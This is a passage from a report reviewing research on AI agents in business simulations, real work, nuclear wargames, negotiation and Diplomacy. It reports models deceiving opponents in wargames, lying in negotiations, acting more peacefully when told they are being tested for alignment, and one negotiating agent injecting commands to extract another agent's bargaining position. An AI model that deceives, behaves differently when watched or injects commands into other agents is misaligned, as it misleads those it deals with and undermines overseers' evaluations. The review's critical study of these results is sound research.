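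The last column gives the share of twice-daily decision points at which the shopkeeper did anything during its least active 30-day period. Many agents became passive for long stretches. *MerchantBench* describes failures in which agents gradually stopped acting, ignored delayed feedback or used their memory to reinforce wrong assumptions. Six of the 16 combinations of model and scaffold earned less than a simple program that followed fixed rules.

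But passivity can't explain the whole gap. With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active nearly all year and made 7,257 tool calls, close to the people's 8,311, yet it finished with less than a fifth of their assets. It kept to a poor strategy all year, earning a higher margin on each sale than the people did but filling only about a tenth as many orders.

Three people are a small sample, and the best models of December 2026 are newer than any in this test. Still, the comparison is more informative than the $63,000 estimate because the people faced the same year with the same tools as the models. *Vending-Bench 2* alone would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look better, since its balance there grew about 19-fold.

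*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a third simulation of a year of online selling, suggests a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models, about 14 times its starting money, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Two GPT-5.5 runs went bankrupt as early as day 17, before they had received any money from sales.

### Whether errors become more random

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that a very capable AI may be a "hot mess" predicts a particular kind of failure, in which errors follow no consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), including Sohl-Dickstein, tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same tasks many times and split the error into two parts:

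error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part that repeats in every run, and variance is the part that changes between runs. If the right answer is 100 and a model always says 110, all its error is bias. If it says 90 half the time and 110 the other half, all its error is variance. The researchers define incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

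On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, models became less coherent the longer they reasoned or acted. This could be partly because models think longer about harder questions, but longer attempts at the same question were also less coherent than shorter ones. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but on hard ones they were often no more coherent than smaller models, or even less so.

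A model can improve overall while becoming more incoherent, meaning that variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose its squared bias falls from 60 to 10 and its variance from 40 to 20. Its total error drops from 100 to 30, but its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%. Random errors are also easier to reduce, because averaging several attempts shrinks them, just as taking the median of a team's forecasts does. This helps less when an agent can act only once. A shipping firm could ask an agent for ten plans and compare them, but its fleet can carry out only one.

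The business simulations don't fit the "hot mess" idea very well. In *MerchantBench*, the standard deviation of GPT-5.6 Sol's final assets with ReAct was only 3.3% of its average across runs. Almost all of its shortfall from the human average was therefore bias, even though each run lasted a simulated year. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes was much less predictable, at 55.1%. Hägele and colleagues studied tasks that take minutes or hours, and a year of selling may produce different errors. So far, the evidence doesn't support relying on randomness to keep a capable system from pursuing a bad goal for a long time.

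### Results from real work

Records from AI companies show how agents perform on real work outside of tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished its researchers' tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

October's agents did better on the longer tasks than March's agents did on the shorter ones. So the length of task that agents could handle at these success rates more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend.

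Success also fell more slowly with length than the simple formula predicts. If failures came at a constant rate, an agent that completed 46% of tasks would complete 0.46², or 21%, of tasks twice as long, but the actual figure was 35%. Agents may repair some of their errors, or some tasks may suit them better than others, whatever the length. If agents always finished half the tasks and never finished the other half, their success rate would be 50% at any length. OpenAI's results by type of work support the second explanation, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they may keep the least suitable ones for themselves.

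In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, was four hours, about 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI.

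Part of this gap comes from how each organisation counts human time. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that an expert on the particular software might be up to ten times as fast. The low figures still matter to anyone who wants to rely on agents, because a firm that handed over 50 15-minute jobs a day would have to find and fix about ten failures. These can be hard to find. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

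Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index of benchmark results.

### Which failures are disappearing

Severe breakdowns like those of 2025 have become much rarer in the best models, and agents running real businesses have improved too. According to Petersson, Andon Labs' agents running real vending machines struggled at first but became workable about six months later. The company eventually decided vending machines were too easy and gave agents a shop in San Francisco, a café in Stockholm and several radio stations to run. The shop and café agents advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff.

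These newer businesses were mostly doing badly when Petersson described them in 2026, usually because the agents made poor decisions, not because they had forgotten what they were doing. At the café, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed to a customer's request for a 99% discount. The radio stations spent their income almost as soon as it arrived. One café and a few radio stations are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but METR found a related weakness in its November tests. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

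Errors of judgement are likely to persist longer than lapses of memory. An agent can use notes and reminders to track which cargoes have moved, but not to detect that it has set a bad price or chosen the wrong project. Developers also find it harder to train models to make such decisions, since they can't check the answers automatically or quickly.

GPT-5.5, which took over the café from Gemini, made a mistake of this kind when the team asked it to justify the opening hours. It concluded that the hours were ideal because past sales showed none outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. The agent would have had to open at seven in the morning for a few weeks to find out whether customers would come then, and pay the staff even if no one did.

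## Simulated wars and nuclear crises

Governments can't experiment with real nuclear crises, so officials and researchers use wargames, in which players act as the leaders in an imagined conflict and see what follows from their decisions. Language models given these roles often escalate the conflict. Some reason shrewdly about their opponents, but there is much less evidence that models would win.

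### What a wargame can measure

Militaries use some wargames to train people and others to answer a question, such as how a crisis over Taiwan might unfold. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that a wargame is valuable because it shows how and why players reach their decisions as well as what they decide, so organisers discuss the game with them afterwards. This is especially useful for nuclear strategy, because nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

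Choosing a move in a wargame is very different from winning a war. The rules of chess determine what each move leads to, but in a wargame the organisers decide, using a formula or their own judgement, and they may be wrong. If their formula rewards bold attacks, bold players will win even if the same attacks would have failed in a real war. Most games also leave out much of what decides real wars, such as ammunition supply.

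A wargame can provide evidence about a player's aggressiveness, consistency or skill. Aggressiveness is how much force the player chooses. Consistency is making the same choice when nothing relevant has changed. Skill is achieving one's aims against a capable opponent without unacceptable losses. A leader who threatened a nuclear strike in every dispute would be aggressive and consistent, but probably unskilled.

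### Early games and the comparison with experts

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had models run invented countries. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, one of five models ran all eight countries in each simulation: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a base version of GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2. Most of the models escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have behaved differently.

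*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. The models and the experts behaved alike on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they wrote out a discussion among the players or simply stated what a team would do. In the written discussions, the imaginary players hardly responded to one another, and the models could not reproduce the influence of players' backgrounds and preferences. Later work sometimes cites the study as showing that models are more aggressive than experts, without mentioning how often the two groups agreed. The study doesn't show which group played better, since the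 more cautious choice isn't always wiser.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

The best-known test is by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself.

The two sides were invented countries, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and 16 army divisions, while State Beta had 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Seven scenarios gave them different reasons to fight, such as a race for rare minerals or a fear that the other side was about to launch a nuclear attack.

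Each turn had three phases:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own abilities.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and said how confident it was.
3. **Decision.** It announced an intention, called a signal, and privately chose an action, which could be different.

Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to guess the other's move. They chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number, which the models didn't see. Complete surrender was −95, returning to pre-crisis positions was 0, a limited nuclear strike was 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres was 1,000. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

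The program also simulated accidents. Whenever a side took a nuclear-level action, even an alert, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more extreme. It told only that side that the change was an accident.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. The table shows wins and losses, excluding games that models played against copies of themselves.

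| Model | Open-ended | With a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 (100%) | 2–4 (33%) | 8–4 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 (0%) | 6–2 (75%) | 6–6 (50%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 (25%) | 3–5 (38%) | 4–8 (33%) |

In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 usually held back while its opponents advanced, but with a deadline it escalated sharply. The median of its highest action in a game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, while Claude's was around 850 in both cases. In one 12-turn game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright.

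Some of this reversal could be luck. If deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's six wins and six losses would still split this unevenly between the two kinds of game about 6% of the time. The deadline games also had different scenarios, with threats such as the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

Models sometimes reduced the force they were using, but none chose any of the eight actions below zero, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The most conciliatory action they took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9% of decisions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

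### Predicting and misleading the opponent

Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points on Payne's scale, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. These errors are hard to interpret because Payne doesn't compare them with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. He also counts a prediction as exact if it is within 50 points. The 11 conventional actions are all numbered between 3 and 100, so a prediction of a diplomatic protest would count as exact even if the opponent sent troops across the border.

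In one of the failures that Payne highlights, Gemini's prediction was essentially right. Gemini expected a nuclear threat from GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning", which is a kind of threat. An accident then turned the warning into an attack, and the result was full-scale nuclear war.

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) also reports deliberate deception, especially by Claude. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. In the middle range of escalation, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Payne concludes that Claude was building trust to exploit it later, and Claude's private reasoning gives this some support. Before one escalation, Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected more restraint and that it would exploit this mistake.

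The signals themselves can't have misled opponents much, however. According to the appendix's description of the turns, each side saw the other's signal only on the next turn, alongside the other's actual move, although another passage in the appendix suggests otherwise. So a false signal could affect a player's reputation but not hide the attack it accompanied. Claude surprised its opponents mainly by departing from its own past behaviour.

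Accidents also make the models look more deceptive than they were. In Payne's main example of GPT-5.2's cunning, the model signalled an action of 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised it to 1,000, the figure in the record.

Payne describes Gemini as a "madman" that used unpredictability as a tool, and says the models' styles resemble those in his earlier prisoner's dilemma tournaments with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. Gemini may be more erratic than the other models, but some of its bravado came from the instructions, which described State Beta's leader as unpredictable and dramatic, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". Gemini repeated that phrase in its reasoning. One of the quotations Payne uses to illustrate Gemini's approach came from Claude playing the same leader, according to the quotation's footnote.

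### What happened in 95% of the games

News reports differed on whether the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games or only threatened to. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) referred to threats in its headline but quoted Payne as saying that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* (Tom's Hardware) reported at least one detonation in 20 of the 21 games.

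In all 21 games, at least one side made a nuclear signal, such as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and in 20 of them both sides did. The paper also reports that in 20 games at least one side took an action numbered 450 or higher, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In the remaining game, between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

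The appendix shows that some of the actions above 450 are not nuclear use. Actions 850 and 950 are threats to launch a strategic strike. Payne says that on three occasions a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If nobody went on to use one in those games, nuclear weapons were used in only 17 games, or 81%. The true share is therefore between 81% and 95%.

Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen less extreme actions.

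A high figure per game is compatible with restraint on most turns. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even the most aggressive model took actions of 450 or higher at most 11% of the time. An average game had about 16 turns and two players, so about 31 decisions. If every decision had an independent 11% chance of reaching 450, the share of games in which at least one did so would be

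1 − 0.89³¹ ≈ 97%.

### Why winning these games is weak evidence of skill

Payne's scoring gave territory to whichever side took the more extreme action, so the win rates partly measure willingness to escalate. For the same reason, Claude's victories can't confirm the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's idea that the side more willing to escalate gains an advantage, though Payne says they support it.

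The rules also encouraged nuclear use. Until someone had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat. Deaths had no effect on the score, so a side could win by destroying the enemy's capital. The models weren't told the numbers behind the actions, but they could see what had happened on earlier turns. Concessions would normally have cost them territory, so it is less surprising that they never made any. A leader who cared more about preventing a nuclear war than about territory might still have made concessions.

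The scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that the nuclear taboo existed for good reason but that all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation.

The LessWrong post also criticises the accidents because they only made actions more extreme. In a real crisis, a breakdown in communications might just as easily stop an attack. The accidents affected 46 turns in 18 of the 21 games, and each model's totals include them. After an accident, no model ever told its opponent that the escalation had been unintended, although the instructions prompted the models to consider doing so. This is a weakness, because such a message might prevent a real war.

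Payne anticipates the objection that Cold War cues primed the models. He replies that a familiar setting lets them draw on what they know, that each model played both countries, and that models given the same material behaved very differently. The differences between models show that the cues did not determine every move, but not how much the cues raised escalation overall, because every model received them. To measure that effect, he would need to run the same games with neutral instructions or with a score that penalised nuclear use.

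skyresearch, in *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, an anonymous critique, objects that the study had no human players, so it can't support claims that models feel less horror at nuclear war than people do. It also notes that GPT-5.2 was OpenAI's leading model at the time, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were mid-range ones. The critique itself miscounts some of the games, but these two points are sound.

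Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, it reports eight comeback victories in one table and twelve in the nearby text. In *Shall we play a game?*, he argues that the findings matter even though nobody is giving ChatGPT the nuclear codes, because deception and risk-taking are important wherever AI advises people on high-stakes decisions.

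### Why models might escalate

Panda and Reddie have published the fullest criticism of how people interpreted the study. They call it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgement. Payne partly agrees, and presents his results mainly as machine psychology. But he also hopes strategists could one day use models to explore thousands of crises, once researchers know where the models reason like people. His study can't show this because it had no human players for comparison.

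Panda and Reddie are not surprised that models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to accept defeat or stop a war after limited nuclear use. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and they voice their doubts only in private. A model trained on published text would therefore learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

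This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the training text. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, said in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* that "it's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," and that researchers don't really know why.

Payne suggests that training on human feedback taught GPT-5.2 restraint, which it abandoned only when a deadline made defeat certain. Even then, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Outsiders can't check Payne's explanation without details of how OpenAI trained the model.

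### What changes when a model knows it is being tested

A model might treat a wargame as fiction and act like a character in a thriller, or it might recognise a safety test and behave more cautiously than usual. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) measured how much telling a model about a test changes its responses.

Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high or low chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario 20 times. Half the prompts began with an extra sentence saying the model was being tested for alignment with human values.

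That sentence reduced the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing to start a war. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest influence on the ratings of 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest influence for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support, and there was no clear evidence that they gave more weight to civilian lives overall.

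The experiment used only one, very direct sentence, so it doesn't show whether Payne's models treated their simulations as stories. But it does show that a model's measured aggressiveness depends heavily on the purpose it infers for the question. A model could therefore give much more peaceful advice when a defence ministry tests it openly than when officers later consult it.

### Consistency over thousands of questions

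The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has tested models on far more questions than a wargame could include. Its *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B recommended escalation significantly more than other models. The models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

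CSIS followed this with a nuclear benchmark built with the AI company Scale AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. About half concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the stakes. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, with the answer choices in random order.

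In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but in only 1.9% of its answers, and it also chose no escalation most often, in 58%.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because he measures nuclear use per game, while Jensen and colleagues measure it per decision. With a 1.9% chance of nuclear use at each decision, about 45% of games with 31 decisions would include it. The rest of the difference could come from his scoring, his scenarios or the models being provoked by an opponent that keeps escalating.

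The models were not very consistent, with all five runs giving the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some variation is reasonable when two options are about equally good, but an official who asked only once would not know that the model might recommend something else if asked again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. The sentences that raised the stakes made three models more likely to choose nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues also cite research in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

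Advice that varies with the country may be justified, since North Korea's position differs from France's. The benchmark has no correct answers, so it can measure aggressiveness and consistency but not skill.

### Games against people

A test of strategic skill needs capable opponents, but very few studies have set models against human strategists. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played the alliance, each representing their own country's views. On every turn, ChatGPT was instructed to weigh Russia's strategic priorities, pressure from institutions and the risk of escalation before choosing a single response.

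Playing against the attachés was harder than playing against other models, because the attachés could draw on professional experience that no prompt contained. But ChatGPT's play also reflected the designers' ideas about how Russia makes decisions, and the version they used was old. To measure the model's skill, the organisers would have to repeat the game with human experts on Russia in its place, against equally experienced opponents, and have judges compare the results without knowing whether ChatGPT or the experts had played Russia.

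## Negotiation, Diplomacy and other games against opponents

Performance in a wargame is hard to judge because the organisers decide what each move leads to. Games with fixed payoffs avoid this problem, since anyone can add up the points. In negotiations scored this way, one of the best language models of 2025 did about as well as trained business students. There is much less evidence about longer games against strong human players.

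### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the points for each outcome, with yours first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the players meet only once, defecting scores more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

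Repeating the game changes the best choice, because players can punish a defection later. One such opponent cooperates until you defect once, then defects for the rest of the match. If the match has a chance *p* of ending after each round, it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. Always cooperating earns you 3/*p* points. Always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or 4 + 1/*p*. Cooperating therefore earns more when *p* is below one half. With a 10% chance of ending, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14, while with a 75% chance, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.3.

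In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested whether models adjust to the chance of a match ending. They ran seven tournaments, and in six of them two language models competed with ten simple programs. One of these was Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Strategies that scored well gained copies in the next phase, and weak ones lost copies. The models knew the chance of each match ending and gave a written reason for each of their nearly 32,000 decisions.

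The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

When matches were short, Gemini almost entirely stopped cooperating and went from 2 of the 24 players to 16. GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever and died out. One of its explanations included the 75% chance of the match ending but still gave building trust as the reason to cooperate.

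The seventh tournament added Claude 3 Haiku, the most forgiving of the three. After an opponent exploited it, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Each model started with four copies. Claude finished with five, Gemini with six and GPT-4o mini with three.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one or two copies means little. Gemini's success in the short matches was too large to dismiss as luck, but a program that always defected would have done about as well. In the longer matches, which had a 10% chance of ending after each round, the winner was an ordinary program that used probability theory to work out which of four simple strategies it was facing. It grew from two copies to seven, while GPT-4o mini reached three and Gemini stayed at two.

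Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models must have been reasoning, because memorised advice is of little use against unfamiliar opponents and varying match lengths. This is only partly convincing, because the models could have memorised the standard textbook advice to defect when a prisoner's dilemma game will probably end soon. The tournaments are better evidence that models from different companies have different habits, which an opponent could learn and exploit.

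### Claiming value and creating it

Negotiators can often change the points on offer, unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a shipping firm and a dockers' union disagree about two issues. Longer notice of shift changes is worth 8 points to the union, while keeping the notice short is worth 2 to the firm. Permission to install automated cranes is worth 8 to the firm, while blocking them is worth 2 to the union. Meeting halfway on both issues gives each side 5 points, but each side gets 8 if the union gets longer notice and the firm gets its cranes.

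Negotiation researchers call this creating value, because the total rises from 10 points to 16. Claiming value means getting a larger share of the total. If the union also talks the firm into a payment worth 3 points, the union ends with 11 points and the firm with 5, but the total is still 16.

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, measure claiming by each side's share of the gains:

share = (value of the deal − value of walking away) / total gains of both sides.

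The value of walking away matters because a negotiator with a good alternative should reject deals that someone more desperate would accept.

### A competition between negotiating agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test of negotiating styles, a competition led by researchers at MIT. They recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. Every agent ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, so differences in performance came from the instructions. The agents negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. In the final round, they negotiated over the price of a chair, and over a tenancy and a job offer that each had several issues to trade.

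Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents on value claimed, value created, the other side's satisfaction and how few turns they needed. They also had a language model rate how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and earned more points overall when there were several issues, but they tended to get less from the deals they did reach. Dominant agents claimed more value from their deals but created less.

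A warmer agent can therefore average more points even if it earns fewer per deal. For example, an agent that earns 45 points in 90% of its negotiations and nothing in the rest averages 40.5, while one that earns 55 points in 70% of them averages 38.5. The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the extra deals, because people who asked for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways.

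The agent that claimed the most value put commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for better terms. A human negotiator wouldn't fall for this, so the result shows a security weakness in GPT-4o mini more than any bargaining skill. The trick also put the agent in the bottom 4% for opponent satisfaction.

The best all-round agent had instructions to prepare thoroughly. Before negotiating, it privately worked out its goals and limits, what the other side probably wanted, and which strategy to use. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for leaving the other side satisfied.

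Most of these results were against other AI agents. According to *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether negotiation works the same way between people, between AI agents, and between people and AI agents.

### Bargaining against trained students

*PieArena* provides some of the best evidence on how models perform against people. In it, students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school played against GPT-5.

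In 68 negotiations with students over the price of a property, GPT-5 got an average of 60.3% of the gains. Adding a scaffold that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round made no significant difference. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so the role could explain part of its lead. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several issues, the students and GPT-5 each played both roles. The students, who had just had extra coaching for this kind of problem, got 53.8% of the gains, but their lead was small enough that it could be due to chance.

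Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested value creation separately by having people negotiate with other people, and models with copies of themselves. Twenty-three pairs of students achieved 87% of the maximum total value. Pairs of GPT-5 agents achieved 96%, but pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents achieved only 80%. These results are weaker evidence than the negotiations against people, because two copies of a model may understand each other unusually easily.

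The models also lied when negotiating against different models. A language model that judged the transcripts put the lie rate at about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied roughly twice as often when price was the only issue, perhaps because claims about costs and rival offers are hard to check. A negotiator that lied more than its opponent by a typical amount gained only about two percentage points of the total.

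These students were a demanding comparison for a model from 2025, but they were not professional negotiators with years of experience in one industry. A union leader who has bargained with the same firm for a decade knows which threats its managers take seriously, and classroom exercises don't test that kind of knowledge.

### Bargaining on people's behalf

If both sides use AI to negotiate, the side with the better model may get the better deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then traded for them without further human input. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, in the market whose deals the employees carried out.

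Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in place of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These are large differences, since the median price was $12. Employees hardly noticed them, and rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions.

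A stronger model doesn't always earn more for the firm using it. In simulated supply-chain negotiations, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports an expected profit of $2,059 for buyers that used GPT-5.2 and $2,782 for buyers that used GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model. GPT-4o mini earned more even though it failed to reach a deal 15% of the time and made some irrational ones. The paper suggests that more capable models negotiate toward balanced outcomes. If so, a firm that wants the lowest price would have to instruct or train its agent to seek it.

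An agent can also do worse because of the people it works for. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each member of a group valued the colours differently. In simulations, agents trading only with one another achieved 59.5% of the maximum possible gains, compared with 53.7% for people without AI. The researchers then offered people the same AI in three forms: an adviser that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own idea, and a delegate that acted alone.

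In *Choose Your Agent*, groups with access to AI delegates gained 8.4 percentage points over the human baseline, while those with advisers gained only 0.6. The gain from delegates was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.10). Players still preferred the adviser, by 44% to 19%. *Choose Your Agent* attributes the advisers' smaller gain to people ignoring or changing good suggestions and falling back on cautious trades, such as one chip for one chip. Time pressure probably contributed, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took about ten seconds to respond.

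Players in that experiment couldn't tell which offers came from an AI. An AI may do worse when its opponents think they know it is one. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI to their opponents. In groups that contained both labels, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. The others left them out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from giving them smaller shares. It made no clear difference whether the instructions described the AI as independent or as acting for a person.

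An AI negotiator could be as skilled as a person and still get worse terms from human opponents. But Godazgar and colleagues studied Americans playing for small bonuses, and managers negotiating a contract might care less about whether they face an AI or a person.

### Cicero and later Diplomacy players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They talk in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. Players need allies to make progress, but no rule forces them to keep their promises.

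In 2022 Meta's Cicero became the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy at a high human level. It combined a language model with a separate planning system, which used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do and chose Cicero's moves in response. The language model then wrote messages that fitted those moves. Across 40 online games, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

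General models can now attempt Diplomacy without a planning system built for it, but some of their orders are invalid. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against a fixed set of AI opponents, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 did best. The game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, an error that specialised programs avoid by choosing from a list of legal moves. There were no human players, so the scores can't show how these models compare with Cicero.

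Training a model on a specific game can also improve its play. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a small model trained for the version of Diplomacy without negotiation. The model chooses orders for one army or fleet at a time, and each of its training examples includes an estimate of how valuable an order is. This training, like Cicero's planning system, provides knowledge of Diplomacy that a general model would have to work out during play.

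In chess and poker, specialised programs surpassed the best human players before today's language models existed. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. General models were still far behind specialised programs in 2025. When o3 beat Grok 4 in the final of a chess tournament for general models that August, Grok repeatedly lost its queen through simple blunders. This evidence is old for such a fast-moving field, and weakness at chess matters less if a model can use tools, because an agent that can run code could consult the chess engine Stockfish.

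### Price-fixing in Vending-Bench Arena

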